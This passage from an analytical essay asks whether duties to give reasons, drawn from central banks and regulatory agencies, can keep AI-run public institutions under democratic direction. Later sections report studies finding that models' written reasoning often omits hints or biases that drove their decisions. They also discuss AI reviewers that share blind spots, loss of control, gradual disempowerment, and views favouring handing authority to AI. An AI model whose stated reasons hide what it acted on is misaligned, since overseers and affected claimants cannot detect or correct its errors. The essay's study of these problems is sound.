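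Such a study would struggle to isolate the ruling's effect. Trump began dismissing commissioners more than a year before it, and in February 2025 he extended White House review to the commissions' draft rules, so the commissions had probably started to adapt. They also issue few major rules. The main problem is that the study would measure the effect of insulation, because the duty to give reasons stayed the same. To learn the effect of giving reasons, researchers need cases in which that duty changed and the overseers' powers did not.

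After the ruling, more of the published reasons may also be pretexts. A commissioner who acts on the president's instructions still has to write a justification that a court will accept, and the president's wishes are usually not enough. But a written record matters more when nobody inside the agency can safely object.

### When delegation is legitimate

Paul Tucker, who spent decades at the Bank of England, sets out conditions in *Unelected Power* under which a legislature may put a decision beyond the daily reach of politicians. The legislature must be able to set a goal that outsiders can monitor. Society's preferences about that goal should be reasonably settled, and politicians must have real trouble committing to it themselves. The agency's tools should be likely to work, and using them should not force it to make large choices about values or about who gains and who loses. The legislature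 also needs committees that can oversee the result.

If a task passes these tests, Tucker wants the law to spell out the agency's purpose, powers, limits and procedures. The agency should publish the principles that will guide its discretion, and disclose enough for legislators to judge its performance and whether the law still makes sense. Politicians should decide in advance what happens when the agency reaches the limits of its powers in an emergency.

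These conditions are stricter than they look. The Federal Trade Commission would probably fail Tucker's tests for independence, even without any theory of presidential power, because its power to ban "unfair or deceptive" practices gives outsiders no clear goal to monitor. The Fed does better on interest rates, but its 2020 decision to risk more inflation to support more jobs looks like the kind of choice Tucker reserves for elected politicians.

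Leah Downey argues in *Our Money* (2025) that even a good mandate is not enough, because democracy requires a legislature that keeps taking part in making policy. She says that if legislators delegate a subject and then ignore it for thirty years, they forget how to think about it, and their legal right to change the mandate means little in practice. She wants them to return to monetary policy at regular intervals, whether or not something has gone wrong. Members of Congress often ask the Fed poor questions, which fits her diagnosis, although they may just be asking what wins votes.

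Van 't Klooster, who thinks central banks have outgrown their mandates, wants elected politicians to authorise the new tasks, because an old law is no evidence that anyone approved of them. This is hardest for the ECB, because all 27 member states must ratify an amendment to its treaty. The treaty also requires the bank to support the EU's general economic policies when this does not endanger stable prices, but it does not specify which policies come first. *The ECB's Neglected Secondary Mandate* (2021), by van 't Klooster and the legal scholar Nik de Boer, proposes that the EU's political institutions tell the bank which to prioritise. That would give politicians a say without a treaty amendment, but the bank would still decide when stable prices were in danger.

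The economic historian Eric Monnet puts less weight on the mandate. *Balance of Power* (2024) compares central banks to the welfare state, because they protect people from financial crises much as public insurance protects them from illness. He argues that their choices about credit therefore belong in ordinary democratic debate. He proposes a European Credit Council, attached to the European Parliament, whose experts would study how the ECB's policies affect lending, public debt and investment. The council could not overrule the bank, but it would help legislators ask better questions, which they would also need for Downey's regular reviews.

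### The defence of independence

Defenders of independence argue first that if politicians can reopen the mandate whenever they like, unions and employers may again doubt that inflation will stay low. The British record appears to support this. Inflation has averaged 2.5 percent since the Bank of England gained control of interest rates in 1997, compared with 7.3 percent over the previous thirty years, according to the Treasury Committee's *Is the framework for Bank of England independence still fit for purpose* (2026), which announced an inquiry.

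That comparison overstates the effect of independence. The earlier period includes the oil shocks of the 1970s, and British inflation had already fallen by 1997, when the chancellor still set interest rates, under a target the government adopted in 1992. Adam Posen, later a member of the Bank's rate-setting committee, argued in the 1990s that countries with strong financial lobbies tend to get both independent central banks and low inflation. If so, independence itself may do little to lower inflation.

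Britain also shows that regular political review of a central bank's goal, the kind of review Downey wants, need not destroy commitment. The Bank of England's remit is reset every year, which the Bank told the inquiry is unusual by international standards, Financial News reported. Elsewhere, central banks often set their own target or share the decision with the government, and may review it only every five years. The Bank wants to keep the essentials of the British system but accepts that ministers and Parliament must decide. Successive chancellors have confirmed the same 2 percent target since 2003, but they have mostly treated the review as a formality.

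The power to dismiss is more dangerous, and Turkey is the clearest recent example. In March 2021 its central bank governor, Naci Ağbal, raised the interest rate by two percentage points to 19 percent. Two days later President Erdoğan, who believed that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed him without giving a reason. Under the next governor the bank cut the rate to 14 percent by December, although inflation was rising. Inflation reached 85 percent in October 2022. Energy prices had risen everywhere, but euro-area inflation was below 11 percent that month.

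The Turkish central bank's legal goal was still stable prices, and it kept publishing a statement with every decision and a summary of every meeting. The reasons it gave were plainly bad, and many economists said so. But the officials who wrote them answered to a president who could dismiss them overnight.

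## Whether the precedents hold for institutions that rely on AI

The case for extending duties to give reasons to AI-heavy institutions is an argument from analogy:

1. Most citizens could not follow the work of central banks and regulatory agencies.
2. These bodies nevertheless stayed answerable to the public and its representatives.
3. Duties to give reasons helped to keep them answerable.
4. AI-heavy institutions are like them in the respects that mattered.
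5. So similar duties can keep AI-heavy institutions under democratic direction.

Surveys leave little doubt that most people could not follow the work of central banks and expert agencies. With some exceptions, these institutions stayed answerable, and giving reasons helped. Stated reasons gave organic growers something specific to attack and helped judges recognize that a commerce secretary's rationale was a pretext, but about forty letters from the Bank of England to the chancellor changed very little. The argument's conclusion also requires more than answerability, because it concerns democratic direction, which includes the power to correct an institution. Still, the record is good enough to make the argument worth taking seriously if institutions that rely heavily on AI are similar.

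### The case for the analogy

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) asks when governments and companies should let AI systems make decisions about regulating AI, such as how capable a model must be before it needs a full safety evaluation. He points out that Congress and the courts have long supervised agencies that are better informed than they are and may have different goals, partly through procedures that require agencies to consider the evidence and give reasons. Caputo thinks that placing the same requirements on AI systems would provide at least a partial guarantee that their decisions serve the public.

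Caputo adds that AI may be easier to inspect than officials. Wilbur Ross's opponents needed thousands of pages of internal documents to expose his pretext for adding a citizenship question to the census. Engineers can read the reasoning an AI system writes before it answers, and they can use interpretability methods to examine the calculations inside it. He suggests that both kinds of inspection could give people a better guarantee than human agencies do.

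Caputo proposes that whoever delegates a decision to AI should state a clear purpose, and suggests that humans might keep some decisions for themselves, such as the rules for autonomous weapons. He would also let the public comment and require the AI to respond. He calls his analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit many of the problems AI raises.

Coglianese and Lehr (2017) had already argued in *Regulating by Robot* that American agencies could lawfully use machine learning, in which a computer finds patterns in data and uses them to make predictions. They concede that the results are hard to explain in ordinary terms. An agency that wants to reduce Y cannot justify regulating X by saying the system has shown that X causes Y. But the system's operators do know what goal they gave it, what data it used and how it searched for the best answer. Coglianese and Lehr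 argue that an agency that discloses these things has probably explained itself well enough for a court.

Judges are usually lenient about complicated science. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume that stored nuclear waste would not affect the environment, because the commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science". In 1981 an appeals court had accepted computer models, provided that responsibility for the decision stayed with "the agency rather than the computer". Coglianese (2021) went further in *Administrative Law in the Automated State* and suggested that algorithms might prove "more faithful agents of democratic institutions".

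This is a good argument that the law would permit such systems, but a weaker one that the public would control them, because lenient judges make the test easy to pass. The technology has also changed since 2017, when Coglianese and Lehr had in mind systems with a single goal that the agency chose, such as predicting which factories will break a rule. An agency that rents a general-purpose language model gets a system trained for thousands of uses, by methods the company that trained it may keep secret. Coglianese and Lehr accepted that a contractor's trade secrets might leave the public knowing the "why" of a decision but not fully the "how", but with a rented language model, the agency itself may be unsure why a decision was made.

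### When overseers cannot judge for themselves

The most developed case against the analogy, in Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), also starts from central banks. Rost divides accountability into transparency, answerability and the possibility of sanctions. He argues that in a central bank these work as separate checks, so if one is weak, the others can make up for it. A bank that publishes little about its reasoning may still have to answer a committee's questions, and politicians can replace its leaders when their terms end.

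Rost argues that all these checks depend on overseers who can judge the institution's work for themselves. Legislators with a few economists on their staff can see whether inflation is on target and whether the governor's explanation makes sense. But if an AI system is far more capable than everyone who oversees it, its published reasoning means little to them. They cannot tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, so they do not know when to impose a sanction, and every check weakens at once.

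He distinguishes two reasons why people may be unable to follow a system, opacity and incomprehensibility. Opacity means that they lack access to its reasoning or the tools to interpret it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes, although the company that made it would not reveal how it worked. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical model, so disclosure would have made it intelligible. Incomprehensibility, which is worse, means that people have complete access but the reasoning involves steps that no human mind can follow. By contrast, a diligent reader can follow even an exhausting 200-page court judgment, because judges think much as other people do.

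Rost thinks research can fix opacity, but incomprehensibility needs a new theory of what makes power legitimate. A system restricted to reasoning that humans can follow may lose the advantage that made people want to use it.

People can sometimes check an answer without following how anyone reached it. Someone who could never solve a difficult sudoku can confirm in a minute that the finished grid is correct. Similarly, if an AI system finds that a woman's income is below the limit for a benefit, people can check that against her payslips, even if they can't follow the system's calculations. They can't check in this way whether the limit should be lower to encourage people to work, because the answer depends on long-term predictions and on values. Incomprehensible reasoning is most dangerous in decisions of this second kind.

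Rost wrote mainly about an imagined superintelligence with a role in government, a much more extreme case than a tax office using a language model. He argues that checks will start to fail together wherever the capability gap grows faster than the tools for closing it. He also considers the objection that any ruler whom citizens cannot understand was bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory. He replies that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to existing institutions, so they are not simply rigged. That is fair, though an AI system that governed well in ways citizens could not understand would still fail them by definition.

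His account of central banks gives their overseers slightly too much credit, since Congress did little to challenge the Federal Reserve while inflation was rising. The Fed still had to change course, largely because anyone can check prices such as that of petrol, so accountability did not depend only on clever overseers.

### What the precedents relied on

The history of central banks and agencies suggests five conditions under which a duty to give reasons helps people to direct an institution:

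- The stated reasons are the ones on which the institution acted.
- Someone competent and independent reads them.
- Someone can refuse to go along with a bad decision.
- Decisions come slowly enough for people to contest them.
- Errors show in results that outsiders can observe.

No institution met all of these conditions perfectly, and the duty to give reasons worked badly where one was missing. For example, officials at Turkey's central bank could not safely refuse to cut interest rates, and no court ruled on the EPA's interim methane rule in time.

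These conditions overlap with the account of control in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines being in control as being able to set goals and reliably achieve them. It argues that people therefore need to sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene in time, and concludes that AI far less capable than a superintelligence can cause people to lose some control. On this view, a legislature could lose control of a benefits system by learning about its mistakes too late.

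### Do models act on the reasons they give?

Many current AI models write out their working before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. It looks like the ideal record for an overseer, so it is important to know whether it is faithful.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint to the answer added. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. According to the researchers' summary, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 percent of the time.

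Later results are more encouraging but vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same kind of test to 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, the least faithful model acknowledged the hint 39.7 percent of the time and the most faithful 89.9 percent. How a company had trained its model mattered more than the model's size. These percentages are rough because automated graders disagree about what counts as an acknowledgement. Three methods of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 percentage points apart. Other attempts to repeat the 2025 test have not matched its figure for R1, possibly for the same reason.

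Using a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the models' working but only about 28.6 percent of their final answers. This is Young's most important result for public bodies, because a citizen who gets a letter from an agency is reading the equivalent of the final answer. An agency could attach the working, but the companies that sell the most advanced models mostly provide only a summary of it.

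An exam with planted hints is very different from a government decision. The 2025 researchers limited their conclusion to tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. When a problem is too hard for the model to solve without written steps, those steps should reveal more about how it reached its answer.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had seven models make decisions much closer to the work of an agency: whom to interview for a job, whose loan to approve and whom to admit to a university. They made two versions of each application that differed in one detail, and looked for details that changed decisions without appearing among the reasons the model gave. They found effects of gender, race, religion, fluency in Spanish and how formally the applicant wrote, though not in every model or task.

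In one test, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, evaluated 2,500 invented loan applications. It approved the loan 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the application said that the applicant belonged to a minority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the cases where that sentence reversed the decision. For two applications with identical finances, it described the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one and as outweighed by a good credit record in the other.

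An effect of 3.7 percentage points is small for any one applicant, but across 100,000 applications it adds about 3,700 approvals. More important, a court that read either explanation alone would probably accept it, because the fault is visible only when someone compares the two decisions. The fault also means that the stated reasons do not constrain later decisions in the way Schauer thought reasons normally do.

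Human loan officers have hidden biases too, but nobody can make an officer forget an application and judge it again with one sentence changed. Arcuschin and colleagues could do this with a model thousands of times, without access to its internal workings. This supports Caputo's claim that AI may be easier to inspect, but the advantage came from running the system on altered cases. Someone who only read the model's stated reasons would have missed the biases. An agency that published excellent explanations but let no outsider test its system would therefore withhold the more useful evidence.

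A tester can still use stated reasons to decide what to alter. Suppose an agency's AI system refuses a man a disability benefit, giving as its reason that he can walk 200 metres. A tribunal could change the figure to 20 metres and run the claim again. If the system refuses him again, walking distance probably did not decide the case, unless there was a second sufficient reason. *Position*, a 2026 paper, proposes using such comparisons in training to reward models whose behaviour matches the reasons they give.

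Another approach is to examine the model's internal calculations. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate these calculations into words as the model writes each step of its reasoning, then use the translation to find where the written reasoning departs from what the model is computing. If such tools become reliable, they will reduce opacity. They would help less with incomprehensibility, because an accurate account of the calculations might be too complicated for anyone to follow.

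### A benefits agency in three stages

The conditions can fail one after another, even if each change seems reasonable when an agency makes it. Consider a hypothetical agency that pays a benefit to people too ill to work. It receives 2,000 claims a day, and its officials work eight hours a day. At first, AI reads the medical records and drafts a decision, and an official decides. Later, AI decides and an official signs. Finally, AI decides and another AI system reviews the decision.

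| | AI drafts, officials decide | AI decides, officials sign | AI decides, other AI reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials handling claims | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| Official's time per claim | 12 minutes | 2.4 minutes | None |
| Condition that fails | Stated reasons may not be the operative ones | Nobody can realistically refuse, and appeals come too late | No independent reader, and errors become hard to see |

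**When AI drafts and officials decide**, most of what made the older institutions accountable remains. Suppose a warehouse worker with a damaged spine applies for benefits. The model turns 80 pages of medical records into a two-page summary, recommends refusal and drafts a letter. The official can open the records, telephone the applicant and reach a different decision in 12 minutes. If she refuses him and he appeals, a tribunal can ask her why.

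The weak point is the model's summary, because the informal style of the claimant's form may lead the model to give less space to the surgeon's report that supports him. The official then decides honestly based on what she has read, and signs a letter whose reasons she believes. But the letter leaves out part of the cause of the refusal, and neither she nor the tribunal knows this. The agency could find the problem by running old claims through the model with the writing style changed.

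**AI decides and officials sign.** After a year, the agency notices that officials accept 97 percent of the AI's recommendations. It understandably concludes that it is paying them just to approve what the AI recommends. It cuts the number of officials from 50 to ten, although the law still requires an official to make each decision.

She now has less than two and a half minutes for each claim. If she spends 12 minutes on a doubtful case, she uses up the time for four others. She can accept a recommendation with one click, but she must write her own reasons to refuse it. Economists distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information and proposes the options. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this distinction to organisations that use commercial AI models, and warns that the system can acquire real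 authority while managers keep the right to sign.

The pace is also a problem. If 4 percent of decisions are wrong, the agency makes 80 mistakes a day. Suppose a new version of the model introduces these mistakes and the first appeals reach a tribunal after 13 weeks. By then the agency will have decided 130,000 claims, 5,200 of them wrongly. Unlike people who comment on a proposed rule, the claimants can object only afterwards and one at a time, and some will be too ill to object.

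Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, identifies another loss at this stage. Companies train their models to follow certain values, and customers can change a model's instructions but not this training. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model before and after the training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified it, and it ranked the interests of various groups in a different order. Leading commercial models were about as rigid as the trained version, or more so.

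A legislature could therefore change the agency's mandate with little effect on its decisions. Suppose it tells the agency to be more generous to claimants who miss an appointment because they were looking after a child. The agency adds the new rule to the model's instructions, but the law still requires each excuse to be "reasonable", and how the model interprets that word depends partly on the company that trained it. Park studied business decisions rather than benefits, and a precise legal test would leave less to the model's interpretation. The risk is greatest where the law relies on judgement, which is where legislators most want their priorities to affect decisions.

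**One AI system decides and another reviews.** The ten officials are signing almost everything, so the agency replaces them with a second AI system that reads every claim in full. This may well reduce mistakes, because the second system has more time for each claim than the officials had. But nobody who is independent and competent to judge the decisions now reads them routinely. The agency's director sees a chart showing that the two systems agree 99 percent of the time, but she has no way to tell whether that means the decisions are good.

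Errors also become harder to notice in the results. People who are paid by mistake seldom complain, and many who are wrongly refused never appeal. If AI decides the appeals as well, a low rate of successful appeals may mean only that the two systems judge cases alike. Inflation figures can expose a central bank's failures because statisticians outside the bank compile them, whereas here the systems under examination produce most of the statistics. Wrongful refusals would eventually increase poverty among sick people, but rents, wages and many other factors affect that too.

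### Can AI systems check one another?

Some of this is a case for better AI reviewers. They cost little, they don't tire, and they can test each decision by altering one fact at a time. Rost suggests that several systems with different goals, each checking the others, might avoid the danger of relying on a single one. How well this works depends on whether they make the same mistakes. For a group of reviewers that read every decision separately:

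mistakes that remain = shared mistakes + other mistakes × (miss rate)ⁿ

Here n is the number of reviewers, and the miss rate is the share of noticeable mistakes that each one overlooks. Shared mistakes come from a blind spot common to all the systems, so no reviewer catches them. If none of the agency's 80 mistakes a day are shared and the miss rate is 10 percent, one reviewer leaves 8 uncaught and two leave 0.8. If 20 of the 80 are shared, one reviewer leaves 26 and two leave 20.6. A third, fourth and fifth reviewer would make almost no difference, although the chart would show more systems agreeing.

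AI models do share blind spots. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how four models judge sources of information. They gave more weight to a source that sounded methodical, but almost the same weight whether its statistics were plausible or impossible. Reasoning before answering did not correct the fault in any of them. Newer models may have overcome this weakness, since they can do basic arithmetic easily when they attempt it. Blind spots that nobody has thought of are a harder problem, because an agency cannot look for them.

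Buying the reviewer from a different company should help, though companies train their models on much of the same text. The agency could also plant claims with known mistakes and count how many the reviewer catches. This would measure the miss rate, but only for the kinds of mistake someone thought to plant.

A better safeguard would be to keep the ten officials but have them decide a sample of claims themselves. Every day they could pick 400 of the 2,000 claims at random and spend 12 minutes deciding each one from scratch, without seeing the AI's decision, instead of spending 2.4 minutes signing each of the 2,000. With 20.6 mistakes remaining among the 2,000 claims, they would find about four a day. That would not directly help most of the other claimants, but within a few weeks the officials would have dozens of examples, enough to notice a pattern such as the model's bias against informal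 writing. They would also keep the skill of deciding claims, which people who only sign decisions tend to lose.

This works only if officials can act on what they find. If they report to a manager whose bonus depends on speed, the manager may not pass the examples on. The officials would need the power to suspend the system, or at least to publish their results.

It also matters who chooses the reviewer. Heldt and Herzog wanted critics of the ECB who had different loyalties from the bank, and the same idea applies to AI reviewers. A charity for disabled people could run its own AI reviewer on behalf of refused claimants and take the worst cases to a human tribunal. Its system might miss some of the same mistakes as the agency's, but the charity would have a reason to look for mistakes the agency would prefer not to find. AI would then help people read the agency's reasons, as lawyers and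 rival scientists do now, without replacing the people who can object.

The benefits agency is an easy case for all these remedies because individual claims are small enough for a human to decide again, so officials can find out the right answer. If the AI system were instead designing the whole benefits law, or setting interest rates by methods that no economist could follow, officials would learn much less from checking a sample of its decisions. Rost's objection applies in full in those cases, and adding AI reviewers doesn't answer it unless people have an independent way of knowing which reviewers to believe.

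### Institutions that no longer need people

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies publicly argued about how much power people should hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some of Anthropic's employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give authority to superintelligent systems. She also reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said people will want to turn over "life-critical, safety-critical cases" to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society. Sam Altman of OpenAI said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

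Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Castro notes that his comments distinguish AI governing people from AI doing more of the work and analysis that people do now. That distinction is hard to draw in the benefits agency. Reading medical records is a task, but a decision that leaves a sick man without an income is an exercise of government power, and the agency moved from the first to the second mainly by giving officials less time to think.

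*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a handover could happen without anyone choosing it, though the companies' leaders debated it as a choice. This is a deeper objection to relying on reasons. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and protest, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. A state that wanted skilled workers had to build schools, and one that wanted a loyal army had a reason to extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues think that this dependence may matter more than elections, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

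Kulveit and colleagues' best existing evidence comes from states that depend on oil. A government with enough oil revenue does not have to tax its people much and can buy the loyalty of the powerful, so it has less reason to listen to anyone else. If AI systems did most of the work and produced most of the tax revenue, Kulveit and colleagues expect other states to become more like this. State employees can also restrain a government, as when officials apply a harsh rule leniently or soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. Competing governments would have strong reasons to replace both with AI, which is cheaper and does not refuse unless designed to.

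If this is right, duties to give reasons may have worked for central banks and agencies partly because governments needed people's knowledge and labour, a need the duties did not create. The census officials who warned against the citizenship question, for example, had knowledge the government needed. Citizens can learn from published reasons that a government has stopped caring about them, but those reasons cannot give it a motive to start again. In the last stage of the benefits agency case, the government needs neither the claimants' labour nor the officials who used to decide their claims, so it could keep sending well-reasoned letters while steadily cutting the benefit.

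The objection is strong but not conclusive. Norway has remained a democracy despite its oil wealth, probably because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners do little paid work in most rich countries, yet politicians avoid angering them because they vote. These examples suggest that a group can keep its formal rights as its economic usefulness declines. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these pensioners live in states that still depend on everybody else, and that no country has yet tested whether votes alone are enough. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. Citizens who noticed they were losing influence might slow that progress, but they would have to act while officials, taxpayers and soldiers still had some power to refuse.

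A legislature can also pass a law that makes an agency depend on it. If the benefits agency's budget and its permission to use AI both lapse every two years unless parliament votes to renew them, the agency needs parliament even when it no longer needs clerks. It would then be explaining itself to people who could stop its work by not voting to renew. But somebody has to enforce the lapse by switching off the system and refusing to release the money. If AI systems also run the treasury, parliament's power depends on whether those systems obey it.
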